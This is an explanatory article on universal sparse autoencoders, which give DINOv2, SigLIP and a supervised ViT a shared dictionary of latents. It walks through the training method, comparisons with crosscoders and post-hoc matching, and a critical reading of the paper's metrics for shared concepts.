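# Universal Sparse Autoencoders and the Concepts Vision Models Share

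## Looking for the same concepts in different vision models

A universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal signals of several image models using one shared list of visual features. It belongs to interpretability research, which studies what networks compute between input and output. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to investigate whether networks with different architectures, training data and training objectives learn the same features. The thesis that they largely do is called representational universality.

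If vision models share features, researchers can apply part of their analysis of one model to the next. Otherwise, they need to analyze each new model from scratch, and Thasarathan and colleagues consider the risks of many models unmanageable when researchers study each one in isolation.

Measuring the overlap is hard. A network represents information as long lists of numbers, and nothing in training makes different networks use the same number for the same concept. One model might represent redness mostly with the twelfth number in its list, while another spreads it across forty numbers. The lists may also differ in length.

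### Activations and the three models

Most current image models are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, classifies images very well when it receives them as a sequence of small square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has its own position in the sequence, called a patch token, and at every layer the model produces a vector of numbers for that position, called the activation. The layers pass information between positions, so the activation for a patch showing a dog's ear also reflects the rest of the image.

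The USAE study compares three such models. One is DINOv2, from Meta AI, which learned from images alone. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a billion parameters on a curated collection of unlabeled images, then distilled it into smaller models by training them to reproduce its outputs. Part of the training objective rewards consistent outputs for different crops of the same image, and another part rewards predicting hidden patches.

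SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, was trained on images paired with text. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes its loss function, which treats each combination of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the two belong together. Standard contrastive training instead normalises each pair's score against the other pairs in the batch. The third model is a plain vision transformer (ViT) trained to sort ImageNet photographs into labelled categories.

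The training signal comes from the images themselves for one model, from accompanying text for another, and from category labels for the third. All three are transformers that work on patches, so they differ much more in objective and data than in architecture.

Some of the differences between the three models' activations are easy to remove. DINOv2 and the ViT have a class token, which belongs to no particular patch, and SigLIP has none, so Thasarathan and colleagues dropped it. They also standardised the scale of each model's activations and interpolated DINOv2's tokens onto the 16-pixel grid that the other two use, so that a given token refers to the same region of the image in every model. The axes remain unrelated, so the 300th number in DINOv2's activation has no particular connection with the 300th in SigLIP's.

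Comparing distances between inputs avoids the need to match the models' axes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) record which inputs lie close together inside each model and measure how similar these neighbourhoods are in two models. They hypothesise a strong form of universality, in which networks with different objectives, data and even modalities, such as images and text, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to drive the convergence.

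An agreement score for two whole models leaves open which features they have in common. Answering that requires some smaller unit to compare.

### Why single neurons are poor units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a neuron, a single number in the activation, can't simply be treated as a concept. First, in some layers the axes, one per neuron, are arbitrary. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse would change every axis but leave the network's outputs exactly the same. Second, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. This happens even in layers where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which makes the axes non-arbitrary and often lines neurons up with recognisable features.

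Elhage and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation. They treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so an activation is a sum of directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference between them. The interference is low when features are sparse, because two features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

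In Elhage and colleagues' simplest demonstration, a small network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it represented only the two most important. When they were rare, it represented more of them, at angles to each other. The data were synthetic, and the researchers say it is very unclear how much of the demonstration generalises to real networks.

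Superposition makes models especially hard to compare, because two networks may combine the same features differently in their neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much this lowers the correlation between neurons. Suppose a neuron in one network responds only to feature k, while the best-matching neuron in another responds equally to k and two other features. If the features are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent k. If the second neuron mixes n features, including k, the correlation is 1/√n.

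They also trained pairs of toy networks on 64 synthetic features. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. Almost no neuron in one network had a counterpart in the other whose mix of the shared features correlated with its own at 0.5 or more. Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can therefore make them look more different than they are.

### The sparse autoencoder

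A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate the visual properties packed together in an activation. It rewrites the activation as a code, a long vector of mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from the code. The entries of the code are called latents. Researchers hope that each latent tracks a single visual property, called a concept, but someone has to check that interpretation against images.

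The USAE builds on the TopK variant that Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe. For a single model it consists of two equations:

Z = TopK(W(A − b))

Â = ZD

Here A holds the activations, one row of d numbers per patch. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b and applies a learned matrix W, giving m scores per patch. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code Z. The dictionary D contains one vector of d numbers for each latent. Multiplying Z by D gives the reconstruction Â, which for each patch is the sum of the active latents' dictionary vectors, weighted by their entries in the code. For example, if a patch's code has 2.1 at latent 40, 0.7 at latent 913 and zeros elsewhere, its reconstruction is 2.1 times the 40th dictionary vector plus 0.7 times the 913th. Training adjusts W, b and D to bring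 Â as close to A as possible.

The dictionary is overcomplete when it has more latents than the activation has numbers (m > d). Thasarathan and colleagues use 6,144 latents for activations of at most 768 numbers. With the extra latents, features in superposition can separate into different latents, while the limit of K active latents means that only a few represent each patch.

Earlier SAEs produced zeros in the code by using an L1 penalty on the total size of its entries. The penalty also shrinks entries that should stay large. TopK avoids this and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly. In tests by Gao and colleagues, TopK also gave better reconstructions than the standard design at a given sparsity, and the advantage grew with scale.

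Some evidence suggests that SAEs recover similarities that neuron matching misses. When Longon and colleagues replaced the neurons of their toy networks with SAE latents, measured agreement rose sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for the pair with 8, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common. Agreement also rose in the deep layers of ImageNet networks that differed only in their random seed.

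### Why latent 40 in one SAE is not latent 40 in another

SAEs trained separately on different vision models can't be compared by matching latents with the same number, because an SAE's latents have no inherent order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an SAE's latents, with the encoder and dictionary rearranged in the same way, gives an SAE that computes exactly the same function. Nothing makes two separate training runs number their latents the same way.

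Reordering the latents does not solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same layer of a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They then paired the latents one-to-one to maximize their similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and dictionary vectors both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Only 42% of the latents were shared, and for a larger SAE on the language model Llama 3 8B the figure was 30%. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones.

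SAEs trained on vision models show the same instability. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with different seeds and found an average similarity of about 0.5 between the dictionaries after matching their vectors as closely as possible. They took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts survive and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every vector had a match with a similarity of 0.5, so the average alone doesn't establish this.

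The mismatch may be less damaging than these figures suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents carried most of the signal needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little effect individually. In a synthetic test, different runs found the same low-dimensional region of activation space but divided it into different latents.

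If an SAE trained on DINOv2 and an SAE trained on SigLIP learn different features, the cause could be a difference between the models or just between the two training runs. Cosine similarity can't match features across the models, because their dictionary vectors are in spaces with unrelated axes. Both models can be given the same images, though, so a comparison has to rest on which features activate on the same inputs.

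### Matching features after the fact

Researchers were already looking for shared concepts in different vision models before the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE). In post-hoc matching, they find features in each model separately and then pair them.

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared concepts by matching individual neurons across eight models, five that analyse images and three that generate them. A generator produces a set of images, which go through each of the analysing models. The method resizes the activation maps of every pair of neurons to a common grid and computes their correlation over all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches. A Rosetta Neuron is a generator neuron with a partner in every analysing model. The method clusters neurons that duplicate one another, typically leaving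 around 50 concepts for a given set of models and images. For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, the concepts included the fish, the person's head and hand, and properties that are harder to name, such as contour and shading.

*Rosetta Neurons* acknowledges that correlation can mislead. In one example, two models' matched neurons activated where a dog's tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible.

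The approach also covers a smaller share of larger networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, including DINOv2 and the image–text model OpenCLIP. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share drops by more than half. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend, so having more candidates to pair doesn't fully explain the growth.

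Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, studied concepts spread over many neurons instead of single neurons. Within each of four video transformers, they tracked regions of video through time, grouped similar regions into clusters, and treated each cluster as a concept. To compare concepts from different models, they divided the area that all the concepts cover by the area that at least one covers. They note that scoring every combination is intractable because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of models. With a thousand concepts in each of four models, there would be a trillion combinations.

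They therefore kept only the most important 15% of concepts in each model and discarded weak matches at each stage before adding another model. This left 40 four-way matches with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible combinations. Some of that gap arises because the procedure required an overlap above 15%. The matches still include recognisable shared concepts, such as a representation in the late layers that tracks objects.

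Thasarathan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the video study, object that post-hoc matching needs compute-intensive filtering or optimisation, scales poorly to many models and lacks the efficiency of gradient-based training. They also say that it rules out translation between models within a single concept space. However, *Rosetta Neurons* presents "model-to-model translation" as one of its results. Its method adjusts a generator's input until the generator's matched neurons reproduce another model's activation maps, which takes up to five minutes per image. This does not provide a direct way to compute one model's full activation from another's.

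The USAE has all the models share a single numbered list of latents from the start of training. Harrish Thasarathan, Julian Forsyth, Thomas Fel, Matthew Kowal and Konstantinos Derpanis posted *Universal Sparse Autoencoders: Interpretable Cross-Model Concept Alignment* as a preprint in February 2025 and published it later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver.

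## Training one autoencoder on several models

Thasarathan and colleagues describe the USAE as a single sparse autoencoder that takes activations from any of the models and reconstructs those of any other. In practice, each model has its own encoder and dictionary, and the models share no weights, only the numbering of the latents. Every encoder produces a code of the same length, and each dictionary has one vector for each entry in the code. A code from DINOv2's encoder can therefore go straight into SigLIP's dictionary, where the value at latent 40 multiplies the 40th vector.

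For model i, the encoder works like that of an ordinary TopK autoencoder:

Z = TopK(Wᵢ(Aᵢ − bᵢ))

The dictionary of any model j can then decode the result:

Âⱼ = ZDⱼ

This is an ordinary reconstruction if i and j are the same model, and a translation if one model's code is used to rebuild another model's activation. Latent 40 has a separate dictionary vector in each model's activation space, so the models' axes don't need to be related. The vectors don't have to be similar or even have the same number of dimensions. But the shared numbering doesn't by itself give latent 40 the same meaning in two models, so training has to do that.

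### One training step

Each step uses a batch of images and every model's activations for them. The algorithm picks one model i at random and encodes only that model's activations. All the dictionaries then decode the same codes, and the loss adds up their errors:

L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZDⱼ‖

The sum runs over all the models, including i, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When the algorithm picks DINOv2, for example, the three terms measure how well DINOv2's codes rebuild the activations of DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT.

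A latent that helps rebuild only DINOv2's activations lowers one of the loss's three terms, while a latent for a concept all three models represent can lower all of them. Since each patch has only K active latents, training favours shared concepts, as Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge. The number of shared latents in a trained USAE is therefore a biased estimate of how much the models have in common. The loss also measures only how well one model's code rebuilds all three models' activations, without comparing that code to the ones the other two encoders would produce.

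Three models give nine combinations of encoder and dictionary. Running all nine in every step would require memory and computation that grow quickly with the number of models. Sampling one combination at a time uses less of both, but Thasarathan and colleagues found that training then converged slowly. Their method is a compromise that encodes one model's activations and decodes to all three models, covering three combinations in each step.

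### Which weights change

Each model's encoder and dictionary share an optimizer, which adjusts their weights to reduce the loss. The published pseudocode computes the loss over all the models but runs only the optimizer of the model whose encoder was used, so when DINOv2's encoder is used, SigLIP's dictionary contributes an error but doesn't change.

SigLIP's dictionary changes only in training steps where SigLIP's encoder produces the codes. In those steps, the only loss term that involves this dictionary measures how well it rebuilds SigLIP's activations from those codes. As written, then, the method trains each dictionary much as an ordinary SAE would, and it is the encoders that must learn to make codes that work across models. DINOv2's encoder, for example, has to produce codes that the other models' dictionaries can already use.

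The stated reason for this rule is to give encoders and dictionaries the same number of updates. If every step updated all three dictionaries, each dictionary would be updated about three times as often as each encoder. The pseudocode omits the usual line that clears old gradients between steps, so it is unclear whether the implementation lets them accumulate. If it does, it also trains SigLIP's dictionary on the other models' codes, after a delay.

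For example, suppose two models, A and B, share three latents, and K = 1. For one patch, A's activation is (2, 0) and B's is (0, 3, 1). The algorithm picks A, whose encoder gives the scores (2, 0.5, 0.3). TopK keeps only the largest score, so the code is (2, 0, 0).

A's first dictionary vector is (1, 0), so the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which is exact. B's first vector is (0, 1.5, 0), which gives (0, 3, 0) and misses the 1 in the third place. The loss is 0 + 1 = 1.

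This step changes nothing, leaving aside any momentum from earlier steps. A's dictionary has no error to correct. A's encoder can adjust only the entry at latent 1, because TopK has set the others to zero, and changing that entry would make B's second number wrong without correcting the third. The error comes from B's first dictionary vector, which should be (0, 1.5, 0.5), but B's optimizer does not run in this step.

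The correction can't happen until B encodes. If B's encoder also produces (2, 0, 0) for this patch, that step moves B's first vector towards (0, 1.5, 0.5), and A's code will then rebuild B's activation better too. If B's encoder activates latent 2 instead, the correction changes B's second vector, and A's code rebuilds B's activation no better than before.

B's errors can also change A's encoder. Suppose B's first vector were (0, 1.2, 0), so A's code gave (0, 2.4, 0). The gradient would then push A's entry above 2, which would bring the second number in B's reconstruction closer to 3 but make A's reconstruction slightly worse.

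### The setup in practice

Thasarathan and colleagues trained the USAE on the final-layer activations of DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised ViT. They chose the final layer because earlier work had extracted better concepts there and estimated their importance more accurately. They used the ImageNet training images for training and kept the validation images for evaluation.

Preparing the activations matters more here than for a single model. The models share a 16-pixel grid so that their tokens line up, because the loss measures how well a code from one DINOv2 patch reconstructs SigLIP's activation for the same patch. The activations were standardised using the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 random training samples, since otherwise the model with the largest activations could dominate the summed loss.

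The implementation differs from the equations in some details. After the encoder's linear layer, batch normalisation rescales each latent's scores across the batch, and a ReLU sets negative values to zero. The researchers also replaced the usual squared-error loss with an L1 loss, which adds up absolute errors. This loss applies to the reconstruction, unlike the L1 penalty that earlier SAEs placed on the code. They say the change improved both training and the interpretability of the concepts. Training took about three days on a single Nvidia RTX 6000 GPU.

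The paper does not state K, the number of latents active at a time, which makes the experiment hard to reproduce exactly. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, later trained autoencoders on the same three types of model. These had eight latents for every number in the activation, as the USAE did, and about 38 were active at a time. The USAE's K could have been quite different.

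Training became sensitive to hyperparameters as Thasarathan and colleagues added models, and they had to search for settings that worked. This weakens their case against post-hoc matching, which they criticise for scaling poorly. Their method avoids comparing every combination of features, but they published results for only three models, and each additional model requires its own encoder, dictionary and loss term.

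A second limitation is that the USAE uses only one layer from each model, which they describe as a tractable first step. It would miss a feature that two models both compute halfway through but no longer represent at the end. Extending the method to other layers would also require choosing which layers to pair, since layer six of one model may not represent the same features as layer six of another.

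### How crosscoders differ

The crosscoder is a closely related design that appeared a few months earlier. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic, first to find features that persist across the layers of one language model and then to compare models. Like the USAE, it has one list of latents and a separate dictionary for each model, but it computes the code differently:

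f(x) = ReLU(Σⱼ Wⱼaⱼ(x) + b)

Here aⱼ(x) is model j's activation for the input x. Each model has its own encoder matrix Wⱼ, but the crosscoder adds the outputs of all the encoders before it forms the code. Each model's dictionary then decodes this shared code. The loss combines the squared reconstruction errors with a penalty on active latents that grows with the length of their dictionary vectors.

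In the toy example, suppose B's encoder gives the scores (0.1, 1.9, 0.2) for the patch that A's encoder scores as (2, 0.5, 0.3). With K = 1, a USAE produces two codes, one from A with latent 1 active and one from B with latent 2 active. A crosscoder using TopK would instead add the scores to get (2.1, 2.4, 0.5) and keep only latent 2. It produces a single code for both models, so they always have the same active latents.

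Researchers using a crosscoder therefore compare the models' dictionaries to find differences between the models. If a latent's dictionary vector is long for one model and close to zero for another, the latent helps rebuild only the first. Lindsey and colleagues used this test to compare the middle layers of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Of one million latents, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and the rest were shared. The researchers called these results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

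The USAE differs less sharply from crosscoders than Thasarathan and colleagues suggest. They say that crosscoders compare states of the same model before and after fine-tuning, while the USAE compares different architectures. But Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, and they note that the method can in principle compare any models. Because the crosscoder spanned many layers, they did not have to decide in advance which layers correspond.

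The more important difference is that, after training, a crosscoder still needs activations from every model to compute its usual code. A USAE needs all the models only during training, and afterwards any one encoder can produce a code alone.

Dhimoila and colleagues tested how well a crosscoder translates between DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT when its encoders are used separately. Their score combines reconstruction accuracy with tests of whether useful information carries over. The crosscoder scored 0.60 with its usual summed code but only 0.32 when each encoder was used alone, while a USAE scored 0.73. The summed code makes translation easier because it already contains information from the model whose activation is being reconstructed.

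A crosscoder's need for every model is not a drawback when all of them are always available. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to study how a vision transformer loses old skills as it learns new ones. They trained the transformer on five image-classification tasks in turn, saved a version after each, and gave all five versions a common code. They could then follow a latent's dictionary vector from one version to the next. In this small experiment, the vectors for features important to earlier tasks tended to shrink as training went on.

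### One image per model for the same latent

Because each USAE encoder works alone, researchers can examine what activates a given latent in each model separately. Thasarathan and colleagues do this with coordinated activation maximization. Ordinary activation maximization creates an image that makes some part of a network respond as strongly as possible. The coordinated version does this once per model for the same latent k:

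xᵢ* = argmaxₓ [zᵢₖ(x) − λR(x)]

Here zᵢₖ(x) is the value of latent k when model i's encoder processes image x. The term R(x) penalises unnatural images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Without such a constraint, the search can produce noise that activates the network but means nothing to a person. The researchers used an existing technique called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. It keeps the strength of each wave fixed and changes only its phase, which determines where its peaks and troughs fall.

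The search for each model runs independently, but all of them target the same latent. With three models, each latent yields three images. If all three images show curves, that is evidence that the latent represents curves in all three models. If the images differ, the differences may show how each model represents the concept.

The published examples include recognisable synthetic images for curves, crosses, round objects, keypads and objects seen from above. Simple patterns appeared at a much larger scale in DINOv2's images than in those for the other two models. DINOv2 also activated the curve latent more strongly than the other models did on photographs, particularly for large curves. This is consistent with the synthetic images, although the researchers did not measure the difference in scale across all the latents.

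A latent that Thasarathan and colleagues labelled "brown grass" shows why the synthetic images are useful. On photographs, heatmaps showed it activating on grass, but for some models the synthetic images also contained birds. The researchers take this as a sign that animals influence the latent too. Heatmaps could easily miss such an influence because a patch's activation also carries information about the rest of the image. A patch of grass might activate the latent more strongly when a bird is nearby, and the heatmap would still highlight only the grass.

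The birds may come from a difference between the USAE encoders rather than between the vision models. Each optimised image depends on both the model and its encoder, and the encoders learn separate weights. One encoder may have learned to activate the latent for a slightly different mixture of features, even if both models represent grass and birds similarly.

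## What the shared latents capture

If the USAE has found features that the three vision models have in common, a code from one model should help rebuild the others' activations. Thasarathan and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet validation images. They scored each reconstruction with R², the share of the variance in a model's activations that the reconstruction captures:

R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

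Here Ā is the model's average activation. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing Ā.

| Code from | Rebuilding SigLIP | Rebuilding DINOv2 | Rebuilding ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

SigLIP's code, for example, captures 36% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, while DINOv2's code captures 31% of the variance in SigLIP's.

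The models' reconstructions from their own codes average 0.66, and the six translations average 0.33. All six are well above zero, so each model's code contains information about the other models' activations. The paper doesn't compare these scores with the best linear map from one model's full activations to another's, so it is hard to say whether 0.33 is high or low. That comparison would separate the information lost in the sparse code from the information the first model never had.

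DINOv2's activations are the easiest of the three models' to reconstruct, whether from its own code or from the others'. SAEs trained separately on each model show the same pattern, with an R² of about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for SigLIP and the ViT. Sharing the latents therefore lowers R² very little for DINOv2 and by about 0.1 for each of the other two. Thasarathan and colleagues take DINOv2's high scores as a sign that its features are sparser and easier to decompose.

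These differences make the raw translation scores slightly misleading. The ViT's code rebuilds DINOv2 with a score of 0.45, while DINOv2's code rebuilds the ViT with a score of 0.31. As a share of what each target achieves from its own code, the scores are much closer, at 58% and 53%. The raw gap is therefore weak evidence that the ViT has most of DINOv2's features but not the reverse.

The researchers also ran the ImageNet-trained USAE on DTD, a collection of textures, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. When each model's activations were reconstructed from its own code, R² for DINOv2 fell from 0.77 on ImageNet to 0.69 on textures and 0.75 on faces. SigLIP fell from 0.61 to 0.54 and 0.52, and the ViT from 0.59 to 0.46 and 0.45. Some latents kept a recognisable meaning. For example, one that activated on animals' lower jaws in ImageNet also activated on human jaws in CelebA. These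 results show that the dictionaries generalise, but the published scores for these datasets don't cover translation between models, so they can't show how well the correspondence between models generalises.

### Do the models use a latent on the same patches?

R² scores a whole code at once, so it can't show which latents the models share. To identify them, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each latent fires, meaning its value exceeds a threshold that the paper does not state.

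Their first measure, firing entropy, describes how evenly a latent's firings are spread over the models. If pᵢ is model i's share of all the firings of latent k, and M is the number of models, then

FEₖ = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A latent scores 1 if it fires equally often in every model and 0 if it fires in only one. Over 1,000 of the 6,144 latents scored 1. A second group clustered near 0.6, and few scored below 0.2.

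The researchers interpret the second group as latents that favour two models over the third. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since a latent that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. But other firing patterns give almost the same score. A latent that fires mostly in one model, with 78% of its firings there and 11% in each of the others, scores 0.62.

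The small number of low scores also depends on the images used. On DTD's texture images, the distribution of scores had a third peak, made up of latents that fire in only one model.

A latent can have high entropy without representing the same concept in every model. Suppose a latent fires 100 times in each of three models but never on the same patches, responding to dogs in one model, windows in another and grass in the third. Its entropy is 1, although it has three unrelated meanings.

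The second measure, co-fire proportion, deals with this problem. A co-fire is a patch on which the latent fires in all three models, and the co-fire proportion for model i is the share of that model's firings that are co-fires:

CFPₖ,ᵢ = (co-fires of latent k) / (firings of latent k in model i)

In the example with dogs, windows and grass, the proportion is zero for every model.

Thasarathan and colleagues report co-fire proportions for the 1,000 latents with the highest energy in each model. Energy measures how much a latent contributes to the average reconstruction:

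Energy(k) = ‖E[Zₖ] Dₖ‖²

E[Zₖ] is the latent's average value over all patches, including those where it is zero, and Dₖ is its dictionary vector. When one of the most energetic latents fires in one model, the co-fire proportion is how often it also fires in both of the others on the same patch. The mean for these latents was 0.31 overall, with 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.27 for DINOv2.

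That is far more than chance for a latent that fires rarely. If a latent fired on 1% of patches in each model, independently of the others, only one firing in 10,000 would be a co-fire. But if it fired on half of all patches, 25% of its firings would be co-fires by chance. The averages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the latents fire.

The paper is inconsistent about how often the latents with the most agreement co-fire. According to the text, about the first 100 co-fire 50–80% of the time, but according to the figure caption, the first 200 co-fire 60–80% of the time. The axis label shows that the researchers took the 1,000 most energetic latents and sorted them by co-fire proportion, so the first latents are the ones that co-fire most, not the most energetic ones.

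Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2, based on DINOv2's lower average co-fire proportion. This measure can't establish that, because a latent co-fires only when it fires in all three models. Each latent also has the same number of co-fires in every model, so a lower proportion for DINOv2 only means that the latent fires more often there. The translation scores are evidence against the suggestion, since the two lowest of the six are between SigLIP and the ViT.

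### Are the important concepts the shared ones?

One of the paper's main claims is that the most important concepts are also the most universal. As evidence, it reports that a latent's energy correlates with its number of co-fires, with a correlation of 0.63 across all latents and 0.89 among those with more than 1,000 co-fires.

A latent's energy and its number of co-fires both depend on how often it fires. If two latents each have a co-fire proportion of 30%, but the first fires on 10,000 patches in each model and the second on 1,000, the first has 3,000 co-fires and the second 300. If they also fire equally strongly and have dictionary vectors of the same length, the first latent's average value is ten times the second's, and its energy is 100 times as high because energy squares the average. A plot of energy against co-fires would therefore slope steeply upward even though the two latents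 are equally universal.

Another problem with the higher correlation of 0.89 is that the cutoff at 1,000 co-fires removes latents that would count against the claim, those that matter a great deal to one model but rarely fire in the others.

A fairer test would compare energy with the co-fire proportion among latents that fire about equally often. The paper gives proportions for the 1,000 most energetic latents but not for the other 5,000 or so, so we can't tell whether the energetic ones have higher proportions.

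Energy is also a narrow definition of importance, because it measures how much a latent contributes to the reconstruction, not whether the vision model's output depends on that latent. A latent with the same value on every patch could have very high energy while explaining none of the variance that R² measures. Important latents may still be more universal, but the published correlations would look much the same if they were no more universal than other latents that fire as often.

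### Shared concepts and model-specific ones

Thasarathan and colleagues chose eight of the 100 most important latents and drew heatmaps showing where each one activates in the three models. One responds to yellow and another to blue. On an image of bottle caps, the blue latent activates on the blue caps precisely enough to show their checkerboard arrangement. Three others respond to thin, wiry objects, to the background behind birds, and to bolts, whether metal or rubber. The last three concern animals: dogs' faces except the eye regions, open jaws, and the faces of animals in a group.

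Other examples include shell, wood and tiling textures, auditoriums, and the places where objects touch the ground. The ViT shares even the detailed animal concepts, although its training labels never marked jaws or faces.

To find concepts specific to one model, the researchers looked for latents with low firing entropy. Those that fired only for DINOv2 often represented features of three-dimensional space. Some responded to edges running towards a vanishing point, and others to scenes viewed at an angle from the left or right. There were also latents for objects at different depths, ground sloping uphill in the background, the top faces and corners of boxes, and the brims of domes.

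Thasarathan and colleagues think these features result naturally from DINOv2's training with image crops and hidden patches. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by comparing versions of DINOv2 trained with and without each objective.

The latents specific to SigLIP connect images with writing. One activates on star shapes and also on the word "star", sometimes on only some of its letters. Another activates on both musical instruments and printed notes, and a third on the letter C. Synthetic images optimised for these latents contain both the object and printed text. The USAE received activations only from SigLIP's image encoder, so those activations must already link a shape with its name. The link probably comes from SigLIP's training, which matches photographs with their captions.

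A latent that fires only in DINOv2 doesn't prove that the other models lack the concept. SigLIP might represent perspective with a different latent, or divide it between several. SigLIP's encoder might also score the perspective latent slightly too low for TopK to keep it. Ruling out these possibilities would require a direct test, such as using SigLIP's full activations to predict when the DINOv2 latent fires.

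The examples are also a selection. Thasarathan and colleagues say that a small percentage of latents are hard to interpret, but they give no count. These latents might still mix several features in superposition, or represent something useful to the model that people find hard to recognise.

A latent's clear interpretation is not strong evidence that the model learned the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 language model with random weights, and automatically generated explanations of the latents could still score highly. The random model differed from the trained one in that its latents seldom reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE with a different seed.

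### Does joint training find new concepts?

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the USAE with SAEs they had trained separately on each model. They could compare dictionary vectors directly because the USAE's dictionary for DINOv2, for example, is in the same activation space as the dictionary of an SAE trained on DINOv2. They paired the vectors one-to-one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.5.

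By this standard, 23% of the USAE's latents had a match in the separate SAE for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT. The average similarities were 0.30, 0.36 and 0.41. Random vectors with the same mean and variance as the SAE's dictionary had an average similarity of 0.13, and no pair exceeded 0.5.

The overlap is clearly more than chance, but most of the USAE's latents have no match. The researchers conclude that joint training also uncovers shared representations that do not seem to emerge when an SAE is trained on a single model. This would be an important advantage over post-hoc matching, which can only pair features separate analyses have already found.

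Separately trained SAEs also differ from each other. When Fel and colleagues retrained SAEs on DINOv2, the average similarity was 0.54, and the pattern was similar when they changed just 5% or 10% of the training data. Retraining alone could therefore account for much of the gap between the USAE's 0.36 and a perfect score of 1.

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings. The 0.54 comes from dictionaries of 2,000 latents, about a third the size of the USAE's. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs for a small language model agreed less across seeds as the number of latents increased. Two runs of an SAE with 6,144 latents might therefore agree even less than Fel and colleagues' dictionaries did.

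Other results suggest the opposite. *Position* (2025), which urges interpretability researchers to prioritize consistent features, reports an average similarity of about 0.82 between runs of a TopK SAE on the language model Pythia-160M. If the separate SAEs in the USAE study were that stable, joint training would be a much better explanation for the low overlap. But agreement between reruns varies too much across setups for a figure from a different setup to settle the question.

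Some unmatched USAE latents have clear meanings, which is also unsurprising. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs that differed only in their seed and found that about 35% of the latents in any one were missing from all eight others. Many of these latents were interpretable. A tenth ordinary SAE would probably have produced some "new" concepts too, without a second model.

Good reconstruction also cannot show that two dictionaries contain the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on the language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens.

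The amount of training could also matter for the USAE, because each step updates only one model's encoder and dictionary. If the separate SAEs trained for the same number of steps, each had about three times as many updates as the corresponding part of the USAE, and some of the mismatch might come from that difference.

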